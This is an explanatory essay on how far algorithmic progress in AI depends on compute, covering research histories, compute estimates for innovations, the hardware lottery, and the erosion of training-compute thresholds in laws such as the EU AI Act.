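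Researchers had four of the six ideas before 2000, so they didn't need the compute of the 2010s to think of them. But the long gaps between invention and use don't show that the ideas lacked only compute. LeCun gives four reasons for the revival of neural networks around 2013: better methods, larger datasets, cheap graphics processors and free software that let others repeat the results. All four arrived within a few years of one another, so the dates don't show how much each contributed. The length of a gap also depends on whose use of an idea we count. By the late 1990s, a convolutional network from LeCun's team was reading 10% to 20% of all bank cheques in the United States, although most machine-learning researchers had lost interest in such networks. The table also lists only successful ideas, leaving out the many published ones that failed even with more compute.

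Limited compute may have held back backpropagation in a more basic way. LeCun points out that from the 1950s to the 1980s, neural networks used units with only two possible outputs, largely because multiplication was slow. With two-valued inputs, a computer only has to add. But the output of such a unit is flat except where it jumps, so its slope is zero and backpropagation has no error signal to pass on. Once workstations approached a million multiply-and-add operations per second, smooth units became practical, and backpropagation, which already existed, became worth using.

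The two recent ideas spread quickly, but by then the field was larger and shared its code, so their speed proves little about compute. The problems they solved are more informative. Researchers needed enough compute to train very deep plain networks before they could discover that these do worse than shallower ones. The remedy, the residual connection, was less new, since an LSTM's memory already carried values forward by addition in much the same way. In this case, more compute seems to have helped researchers find the problem more than it helped them think of the solution.

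### What the experiments cost

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, measured how much compute researchers used to develop newer methods. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed 36 innovations in the pre-training of two openly documented language models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he went back to the original paper and added up the operations used to train every model in it, including the ablations. He also recorded the speed of the hardware in TFLOP/s, or trillions of operations per second. These are some of his estimates:

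| Innovation | Year | Total FLOP | Hardware (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to split text into tokens | 2015 | 9.0 × 10^18 | 23 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | 85 |
| ZeRO, which divides a model's training memory among chips | 2019 | negligible | 50,000 |
| RMSNorm | 2019 | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.1 × 10^23 | not available |
| DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which saves memory | 2024 | 1.6 × 10^23 | not available |

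The Transformer took little compute to develop. Its published experiments used about as many operations as Hernandez and Brown estimate for training the LSTM translation system of 2014, and they ran on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Google could therefore have run them three years earlier, but in 2014 it lacked the design and the prior work on attention and residual connections.

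Nine of the 36 innovations, including ZeRO, needed many chips but hardly any operations. Most of them do the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers could check them with a few training steps on a large cluster instead of a full training run.

Among the rest, the compute used per innovation grew 2.53-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.86 to 3.38. Performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers must also have roughly doubled their spending each year. This could mean that the ideas that needed little compute ran out, or equally that researchers used larger budgets because they had them. Barnett leans towards the second explanation when he notes that researchers short of compute would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier.

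About half of the innovations took no more compute to develop than training GPT-2, and Barnett classifies seven of the 36, including RMSNorm and AdamW, as coming from universities. This is evidence against the view that invention generally requires the largest budgets, but Barnett counted only the experiments reported in the papers. He left out failed attempts, the earlier research behind each idea and most of the later tests at larger scale.

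Those omissions could be large. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. It also cites an inconclusive attempt to measure whether more researchers can make up for less experimental compute.

### Which inventions need scale to pay off

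An invention can take little compute to develop and still need a lot of it to be useful. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, call an advance compute-dependent if its main benefits appear at large scale, and compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale. They point out that researchers often discover compute-dependent methods in small experiments.

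They first estimated compute-equivalent gains from published results: 20- to 50-fold for the Transformer, 7- to 11-fold for mixture-of-experts models, and 4.8- to 7-fold for sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. They classed all three as compute-dependent. Rotary encoding of word order and layer normalization, which they classed as compute-independent, each gained about 1.7-fold. The largest gains therefore came from methods that need scale. But most of these estimates compare systems at a single budget, so they classified the methods more by argument than by measurement.

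They then trained small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each. They added one method at a time and measured how many steps the altered model needed to match the unaltered one:

| Method | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention, which stores less about each token | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
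| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of the last two, plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The two attention methods hurt the smaller model and made little difference to the larger one, as Sanderson and colleagues expected. But the supposedly scale-independent methods lost much of their advantage in the larger model, and the combined gain fell by almost half. If that decline is real, these methods also depend on scale, but they help less as models grow.

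The experiment is too small to settle this. The larger model used only about 2.2 times the compute of the smaller one, and 50,000 steps is a twelfth of the usual training for a model of its size. The published figures also conflict. Both attention methods reached a lower loss than the unaltered 110-million-parameter model, so by the group's definition their gains at that size should be at least 1.

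Still, the results illustrate a risk in choosing ideas by small tests. In an interview that Sanderson and colleagues quote, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean says researchers test ideas at small scale, try the ones that work at medium scale, and then move those that still work to larger experiments. A method with a gain of 0.52 would fail the small-scale test, and residual connections might have failed it too. Gundlach and colleagues warn that such inventions may look modest until someone commits substantial compute to them.

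Mixture-of-experts models probably had to wait for more compute. Sanderson and colleagues trace the idea to 1991, but its success in large language models depended on ways to spread the experts over many chips. More compute made the idea valuable and gave researchers a reason to solve the problems that had kept it from working.

### The hardware lottery

The type of hardware matters as well as the amount of compute, because a chip performs some kinds of calculation much faster than others. Hooker coined the term *hardware lottery* for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals.

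Her main example is the long wait for deep neural networks. Ordinary processors suit complicated sequences of instructions, but they are slow at large matrix multiplications because data has to pass through a narrow channel between processor and memory. Graphics processors, designed for video games and animation, do many simple calculations at once, which happened to be what neural networks needed. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics processors.

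Convolution suits these chips because its calculations can run in parallel. A detector covering 5 by 5 pixels can sit in nearly 40,000 positions on a 200 by 200 pixel image, and the result at each position doesn't depend on the results at the others. Attention has the same advantage over the LSTM, which processes a sequence one step at a time.

This luck may have brought the crossover forward by roughly a decade. Cireşan and colleagues trained their digit networks 40 times faster on a graphics card than on an ordinary processor. If processors double in speed every two years, a 40-fold improvement takes nearly 11 years, so without graphics cards the plain networks of 2010 would have become equally practical around 2021. Hand-built systems or some other method might have moved ahead in the meantime.

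To show that luck decided the winner, we would also need to find a rival method that would have done better on different chips. Hooker concedes that this is hard to test. She discusses capsule networks, an alternative to ordinary convolutional networks that runs reasonably well on standard processors but very slowly on graphics processors and TPUs. She doesn't claim that capsule networks would have won.

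The LSTM is a better test. The modernized, parallel version that Danieli and colleagues trained roughly matched a Transformer, so part of the Transformer's lead came from its fit with the chips. But a plain LSTM falls behind even when researchers measure compute in operations instead of time, so the fit can't explain the whole lead.

Fast hardware was not enough by itself either. In the early 1990s, LeCun's colleagues at Bell Labs built a chip called ANNA that ran a convolutional network about 500 times faster than the best workstations. It came close to commercial use, but its developers replaced it with software running on programmable chips. LeCun thinks graphics processors succeeded because they were widely available, flexible and well supported by software.

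Researchers also influence hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) makes this point in reply to Hooker and recommends developing algorithms for new kinds of hardware before they are common, which would also create a market for them. Google designed its TPUs around the matrix multiplications that neural networks already used. Hardware influences algorithms too. FlashAttention, for example, reorganizes the attention calculation to move less data in and out of a graphics processor's slow memory. In the experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, it shortened training of the larger model from 484 to 320 minutes.

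This feedback can make it hard to replace a method that succeeded early. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips tuned for Transformers may hold back text diffusion, a method that refines a whole passage in several rounds instead of writing it one token at a time.

### What would researchers have found with a fixed budget?

The same feedback may operate through budgets. In an appendix published in September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ask why algorithmic progress in language models has favoured large scale. They start from the usual assumption that better algorithms multiply the value of compute:

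capability = A × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. They contrast this with an extreme case in which algorithms help only as far as there is compute to use them:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose A and T are both 10, so capability is 100 under either formula. If researchers raise A to 1,000 and compute stays at 10, the first formula gives 10,000, but the second still gives 100. If compute then rises to 1,000, the second formula gives a million. Under the second formula, a field with fixed compute would reach a capability of T² and improve no further, however much its researchers raised A. Gundlach and colleagues take a milder view and expect limits on compute to slow algorithmic progress substantially.

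Another explanation from Cunningham and colleagues is that researchers may have found methods that favour large scale because the field was scaling. Economists call this *directed technical change*, where inventors look for methods suited to the resources they have or expect to have. A field with a fixed budget might have looked for better ways to use small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

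In support, they imagine a world in which people know how to build superintelligence but lack the compute to run it. They suggest this hasn't happened because nobody has a reason to look for such designs, or a way to test them. If researchers lacked only the incentive, a fixed compute budget would redirect their work, but if they need large experiments to find good ideas, it would also slow them down. People do sometimes design for machines they don't have. Hooker's example is Charles Babbage, who designed a programmable computer in 1837 but could not build it, and later engineers had to rediscover his main ideas.

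The history of machine learning gives some support to directed change. When large networks were too slow to train in the 1990s, many researchers turned to support vector machines, so a shortage of compute did not stop invention. But the alternatives might not have kept pace with networks that had more compute.

Recent results at small scale also count against the extreme formula, because they show substantial gains, though slower ones than at the frontier. Cunningham and colleagues quote estimates that algorithms improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of leading models. The contest to train a small version of GPT-2 is further evidence of small-scale gains. However, the people who made these gains could borrow ideas that others had found with much larger budgets, so the results don't show how a whole field would fare without growing compute.

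DeepSeek is also an imperfect test, because it had less compute than its rivals but a great deal by historical standards. Sanderson and colleagues note that the company trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million processor-hours, compared with 30.8 million for a similar Llama model, despite restrictions on the chips it could buy. But Barnett estimates that the experiments behind its multi-head latent attention alone took nearly 4,000 times as many operations as those behind the Transformer.

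Ho and colleagues propose measuring how much capability improves at fixed budgets of different sizes, but leave this to future work. Such measurements would show how much more capability improves at larger budgets, but not why, because both explanations predict larger gains at larger budgets while the field is growing. Once growth stops, improvement at a fixed budget should fade if compute was the source of the gains. If researchers were instead choosing work that suited their budgets, improvement should continue, perhaps after a pause while they change direction. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that few studies have tested scaling laws directly on constrained hardware, so there is little research to draw on.

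An experiment could imitate such a stop. For a related question, Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and compute, with AI agents as a cheaper substitute for people. Here, all teams would start from the same methods, but some would seek the best result on a small fixed compute budget and others on a growing one. The organizers would then test every team's methods at both small and large scale. If the fixed-budget teams kept improving and won at small scale, that would support directed change. If they stalled and the other teams' methods won at both scales, the growing compute was probably producing the inventions.

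## What does the answer imply for compute rules and sudden algorithmic gains?

Several laws use training compute thresholds to identify AI models that need close attention. Compute is a fair guide to what a model can do only while methods stay roughly the same. As developers learn to reach the same capability with less compute, a fixed threshold fails to cover more of the models lawmakers meant to include. How fast this happens, and whether limits on compute would slow it, depend on whether new methods help equally at every scale and whether researchers need growing amounts of compute to find them.

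### Thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, still has this figure. It also requires the European Commission to change the threshold when necessary to keep up with "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency".

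According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the developer of a model above the compute threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold.

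Enforcement of the EU's AI Act changed in 2026, but its compute threshold did not. The July amendments postponed some other duties but not those for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

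President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed later that year, uses the same threshold.

Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute usually lowers the loss, a lower loss usually means more capability, and more capability usually means more risk, but each relationship is only approximate. Compute still has practical advantages as a measure. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and the companies that rent out chips can check it without seeing the model's design. A developer who sticks to one method also can't use less compute without making the model worse, though new methods make this possible.

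### How fast a threshold erodes

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability at between 3-fold and 60-fold, a range taken from statistical studies of published models. If the yearly factor is g, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take 10^25/g^t after t years. It reaches 10^24 when g^t = 10, so t = log 10 / log g:

| Yearly fall | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^22 FLOP |
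|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 13 months | 20 months |

Heim and Koessler calculate that one A100 graphics processor running at full speed performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, or about 10^22 in a year. The last column therefore shows roughly when a single processor could do the same training in a year. This ignores the processor's memory limits and the fact that real training runs well below full speed. Barnett thinks compute controls would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

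Cheaper hardware adds to the effect. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million, assuming a low rental price, and that compute per dollar doubles about every 2.1 years. At the 3-fold rate, the same capability would take a tenth of the compute after 2.1 years. Each operation would also cost half as much, so the total cost would fall to about $350,000.

The 60-fold rate depends heavily on a few outliers and is probably too high for planning. But it includes savings from distillation, which matter for a compute threshold because a distilled model can be as capable as a model above the threshold while staying below it.

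### Gains that are the same at every scale

If a new method shifts the curve, everyone who knows about it saves the same proportion of compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of such savings. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given capability, and the performance effect is that each developer gets more capability from the same budget.

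Suppose three developers can use 10^26, 10^24 and 10^22 FLOP, and some dangerous capability takes 10^25. The largest developer can reach it now. At the 3-fold rate, the second can reach it in 2.1 years and the third in 6.3 years. By the time the second developer gets there, the largest can do with 10^26 FLOP what used to take 10^27, so its lead is as large as before.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that the biggest spenders will usually discover dangerous capabilities first. Governments could require them to test for such capabilities and share what they find, and could then prepare defences before others catch up. In this example, governments would have about two years at the 3-fold rate but only seven months at the 60-fold rate. Defence may also fail in fields that favour the attacker, such as biotechnology.

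The lead can shrink or grow for other reasons. Where performance has a ceiling, as in reading handwritten digits, smaller developers catch up once the leader has little left to gain. Leaders can also protect their lead by keeping new methods secret. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training in detail in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. A company that publishes a model's parameters lets everyone use that model without having to train one.

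With shifts, a training run at a fixed compute threshold achieves more each year, at the full rate of progress in methods. Regulators could in principle correct for this by lowering the threshold each year by the same factor that methods improve. A cap on the size of training runs would do little to slow the discovery of such methods, because researchers can find and test them in small runs. If methods improved 3-fold a year under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, then after five years a run at the cap would match a run using the old methods and 243 times as much compute.

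### Gains that grow with scale

A method that tilts the curve helps large developers more. Take the earlier example of an old method with an exponent of 0.08 and a new one with 0.10, and suppose the new method gives a 10-fold gain in a run of 10^24 FLOP. The table compares it with a method that gives a 10-fold gain everywhere:

| Developer's budget (FLOP) | Worth in old compute, same gain everywhere | Worth in old compute, tilted curve |
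|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 10^23 | 3.2 × 10^22 |
| 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 10^27 | 3.2 × 10^27 |

In both cases, a run of 10^24 FLOP now does what used to take 10^25, so the threshold has weakened equally at that point. But with the tilted curve, the smallest developer gains only 3.2-fold and the largest 32-fold, so the gap between them is ten times wider than before.

If later gains also weaken at small scale, the capability takes longer to reach small developers. Suppose the compute it needs falls 3-fold a year from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP, then 2-fold a year to 10^23, and then 1.5-fold a year to 10^22. These steps take 2.1, 3.3 and 5.7 years, so the developer with 10^22 FLOP waits about 11 years, instead of 6.3 at a steady 3-fold a year.

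Some historical evidence supports this pattern. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at a budget of 10^16 FLOP, methods may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement they expect from hardware over the same period. At about 10^22 FLOP, they estimate that methods improved by a factor in the thousands, although that figure depends on a long extrapolation.

Tilts also make past rates of progress a poor guide to how fast a compute threshold will erode. In Gundlach and colleagues' mixture-of-experts example, a threshold based on what ordinary Transformers can do would not erode, but a regulator who relied on the yearly gain of 63% over LSTMs would lower it every year. In practice, developers have matched recent models with much less compute, so some erosion continues.

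A cap on training runs works better against this kind of gain, because it keeps developers from using the part that appears only above the cap. It may also keep them from noticing the method, if the method looks unimpressive in the runs they are allowed to do.

### Gains from better data

Who benefits from better data depends on who can get it. Anyone can train on a public collection of filtered web pages, but only rich companies can pay hundreds of experts to write examples. Pilz and colleagues note that if one developer held most of the high-quality data, that advantage could matter more than differences in compute efficiency.

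A compute threshold counts FLOP regardless of the quality of the training text. In Patel and Han's small experiments, models trained on 2025 datasets needed one-twelfth of the compute to reach the same performance as models trained on 2019 datasets. If the same gain held for large models, which is uncertain, a run of 10^24 FLOP on the newer text would outperform one of 10^25 FLOP on the older text.

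The problem is worse for specialized models. According to Pilz and colleagues, AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took only about 10^20 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. Heim and Koessler doubt that compute thresholds suit such biological tools, because data quality matters more for them and many groups can afford the compute.

The AI Act partly allows for these differences. The Commission can consider the quality and size of the training data when it designates a model, and an introductory note to the act suggests counting the compute used to generate synthetic data. But a cap on large training runs would hardly slow research on data selection, because selection methods rank similarly in small and large models.

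### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute thresholds erode but defend them for a limited purpose. They think regulators should use a threshold only to choose which models to look at first. The safeguards a model needs should then depend on tests of the model itself. A threshold used this way can be imprecise, because a harmless model above it only has to undergo some extra testing, and other laws can deal with many of the risks from models below it.

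They also doubt that the threshold should simply fall in step with gains in algorithmic efficiency. Lowering it keeps it tied to a fixed capability but extends the rules to universities and small companies. As regulators learn that models of a certain size are harmless, or society gets better at coping with them, the threshold could stay where it is or even rise. The rate of algorithmic progress therefore sets only an upper limit on how fast the threshold needs to fall.

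Europe already faces pressure in the other direction. By Heim and Koessler's count, only a handful of models were above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2024. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass that threshold within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Experts and EU governments had asked for an update to the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to one.

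One option is a threshold that moves automatically, for example by staying at a tenth of the largest model's compute. This keeps the number of covered models small, but models with only older capabilities are no longer covered. Suppose the threshold starts at 10^25 FLOP and rises 4-fold a year with the largest runs, while the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year. After 2.1 years, the threshold has risen about 18-fold and the compute needed for the original capability has fallen 10-fold. Matching the models first covered would then take about 1/180 of the threshold.

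Another option is to regulate effective compute, which includes gains in efficiency. Heim and Koessler recommend against this for now. Regulators would have to choose a performance test, developers could deliberately do badly on it, and nobody would know the result before training. The choice of test would matter a great deal, since the gains from InstructGPT differed widely from one test to another.

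Part of Heim and Koessler's advice is now out of date. They proposed counting only pre-training, the long initial run, because later training usually added about 1% to the compute and at most about 14% in large models. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, find that improvements increasingly come from later training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to such reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times the pre-training compute, a gain that a count of pre-training alone would leave out.

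### Algorithmic overhang

A compute threshold is least useful if capability can jump without more compute. In an *algorithmic overhang*, existing hardware could support far more capability than current methods get from it, so a better method could bring a sudden jump. There was probably an overhang before AlexNet, since the methods of 2019 might have matched its performance on much older hardware. Nobody can measure today's overhang this way, because that would require methods that haven't been invented yet.

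Gains that build up under a cap are different, because researchers already know the methods and use them in every run the cap allows. Suppose governments cap training runs at 10^25 FLOP for five years, while methods improve 3-fold a year at every scale and the hardware available for a single run grows 4-fold a year. Developers get the 243-fold gain from better methods gradually over the five years, but when the cap ends, they can suddenly use about 1,000 times more compute in a single run. If the new methods also tilted the curve as in the example above, the larger runs would bring a further five- to six-fold gain. A cap that also stopped hardware growth would prevent most of the jump when the cap ends.

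A new method could cause a sudden jump because companies that already have data centres, which take years to build, can use it in their next training run. Important methods may also arrive in bursts. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the progress they estimate, on a logarithmic scale, to the move from LSTMs to Transformers, and describe long periods of small refinements between rare changes of design. Barnett considers a far more efficient new approach speculative but warns that it could make compute thresholds obsolete.

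So far, however, individual inventions have mostly brought modest gains. The training compute needed to reach AlexNet-level accuracy fell 44-fold, but the largest single step was only 4.3-fold, and most of the changes researchers have tested in language models gave gains of less than 2-fold. Even a 10-fold gain equals only 1.7 years of growth in training compute at 4-fold a year. Heim and Koessler likewise expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually.

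This record is less reassuring if the next important method's advantage grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM in small runs, but they extrapolate a 352-fold gain from the original move to Transformers at about 10^22 FLOP, the level they use for notable models in 2023. That gain appeared slowly because training budgets took years to grow. A similar method discovered today could deliver its gain faster because the large data centres are already built.

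Suppose a new method has a scaling exponent of 0.10, against 0.08 for the old one, and the two perform equally in a test at 10^19 FLOP. The new method would then be worth 3.2 times as much compute at 10^21 FLOP, 10 times at 10^23 and 56 times at 10^26. Developers who tested it at several sizes would see the gain growing, but an outsider who read only the first result would have no reason to expect it. The 56-fold figure extends a straight line over seven powers of ten, so it illustrates what a difference in exponents could do and is not a forecast.

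### Would limits on compute slow research?

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* gives a simple model in which the efficiency of methods, A, improves through experiments that use compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

Here β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ describes how much extra experiments help. If E grows steadily, A's growth rate settles at λ/β times E's. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker combine this with the steady past growth of compute and of METR's time horizon. They conclude that halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of the time horizon.

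In OpenAI's spending projections, compute grows more slowly from about 2028. Under those projections, the model predicts that AI systems would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 if past trends continued. They would reach an 80% success rate seven years later than the trend suggests. This delay is longer because the 80% milestone is further away, so more of the progress towards it happens during the slowdown.

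If experimental compute stopped growing, the same equation, with β set to 1 for illustration, implies that A would increase by the same amount each year instead of the same percentage. Methods that had been improving 3-fold a year would then improve 6.5-fold over the next five years instead of 243-fold.

The evidence for this model is limited. Within two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the time horizon rose with compute roughly as the model requires. This tests how compute affects capability when the method is fixed, but not the more important assumption that experimental compute, rather than the number or skill of researchers, drives invention. The forecast also concerns all research compute. Under a legal cap on the size of single runs, companies could spend their spare chips on more experiments, so the cap might slow research much less than forecast.

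Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, makes nearly the opposite assumption. He asks whether AI systems that do AI research could make progress accelerate with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. For that to happen, the systems would have to improve fast enough in two ways. They would have to take over a growing share of research tasks, because the tasks left to people would otherwise slow progress. They would also have to do more research with the same chips, or the fixed compute would be spread too thinly across the tasks they had taken over.

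Tadepalli measures the share of tasks and efficiency by how many times each doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates only if both numbers are above 1. He estimates 3.45 for the share of tasks (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Progress accelerated in 49% of his simulations, ranging from 0% in the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains to 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

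The model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of that compute would prevent the acceleration. If past efficiency gains depended on growing compute budgets, rates from that period would overstate what researchers could achieve with fixed compute, and 49% would probably be too high.

### Restricting research

Barnett describes how governments could restrain AI development if they decided to. They would ban training runs above a compute threshold, move AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips. They would also restrict research that weakens the threshold, such as work on general AI capabilities or on spreading one training run over many small clusters. Otherwise, each improvement in efficiency would force them to lower the threshold and monitor smaller groups of chips.

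He argues that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain progress for more than a few months. Governments could enforce these restrictions by keeping track of researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. Few people can currently advance the leading models, so a government that recruited them for a secret programme might find it hard to hide the programme.

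Barnett also acknowledges serious difficulties. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and governments may not let foreign inspectors into classified programmes. If AI systems could do the research themselves, tracking people would achieve much less. He adds that nobody knows where the point of no return is, and recommends early steps such as tracking chips, which would keep the option open at a fairly low cost. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can lock in ineffective measures but waiting can leave society exposed.

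Past inventions raise two further objections. It is hard to predict which research will improve general capabilities. Attention, for example, came from work on translation, and residual connections came from work on image recognition. Important experiments can also be small. A system for monitoring large clusters would have missed the experiments behind the Transformer, which ran on a single machine.

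How much restrictions on research would add to a limit on total compute depends on what researchers need to invent better methods. If they need ever more compute, the compute limit would slow their work by itself. If small experiments are enough, restricting research would matter much more but would also be hardest to enforce, because the forbidden work would need only a few chips.
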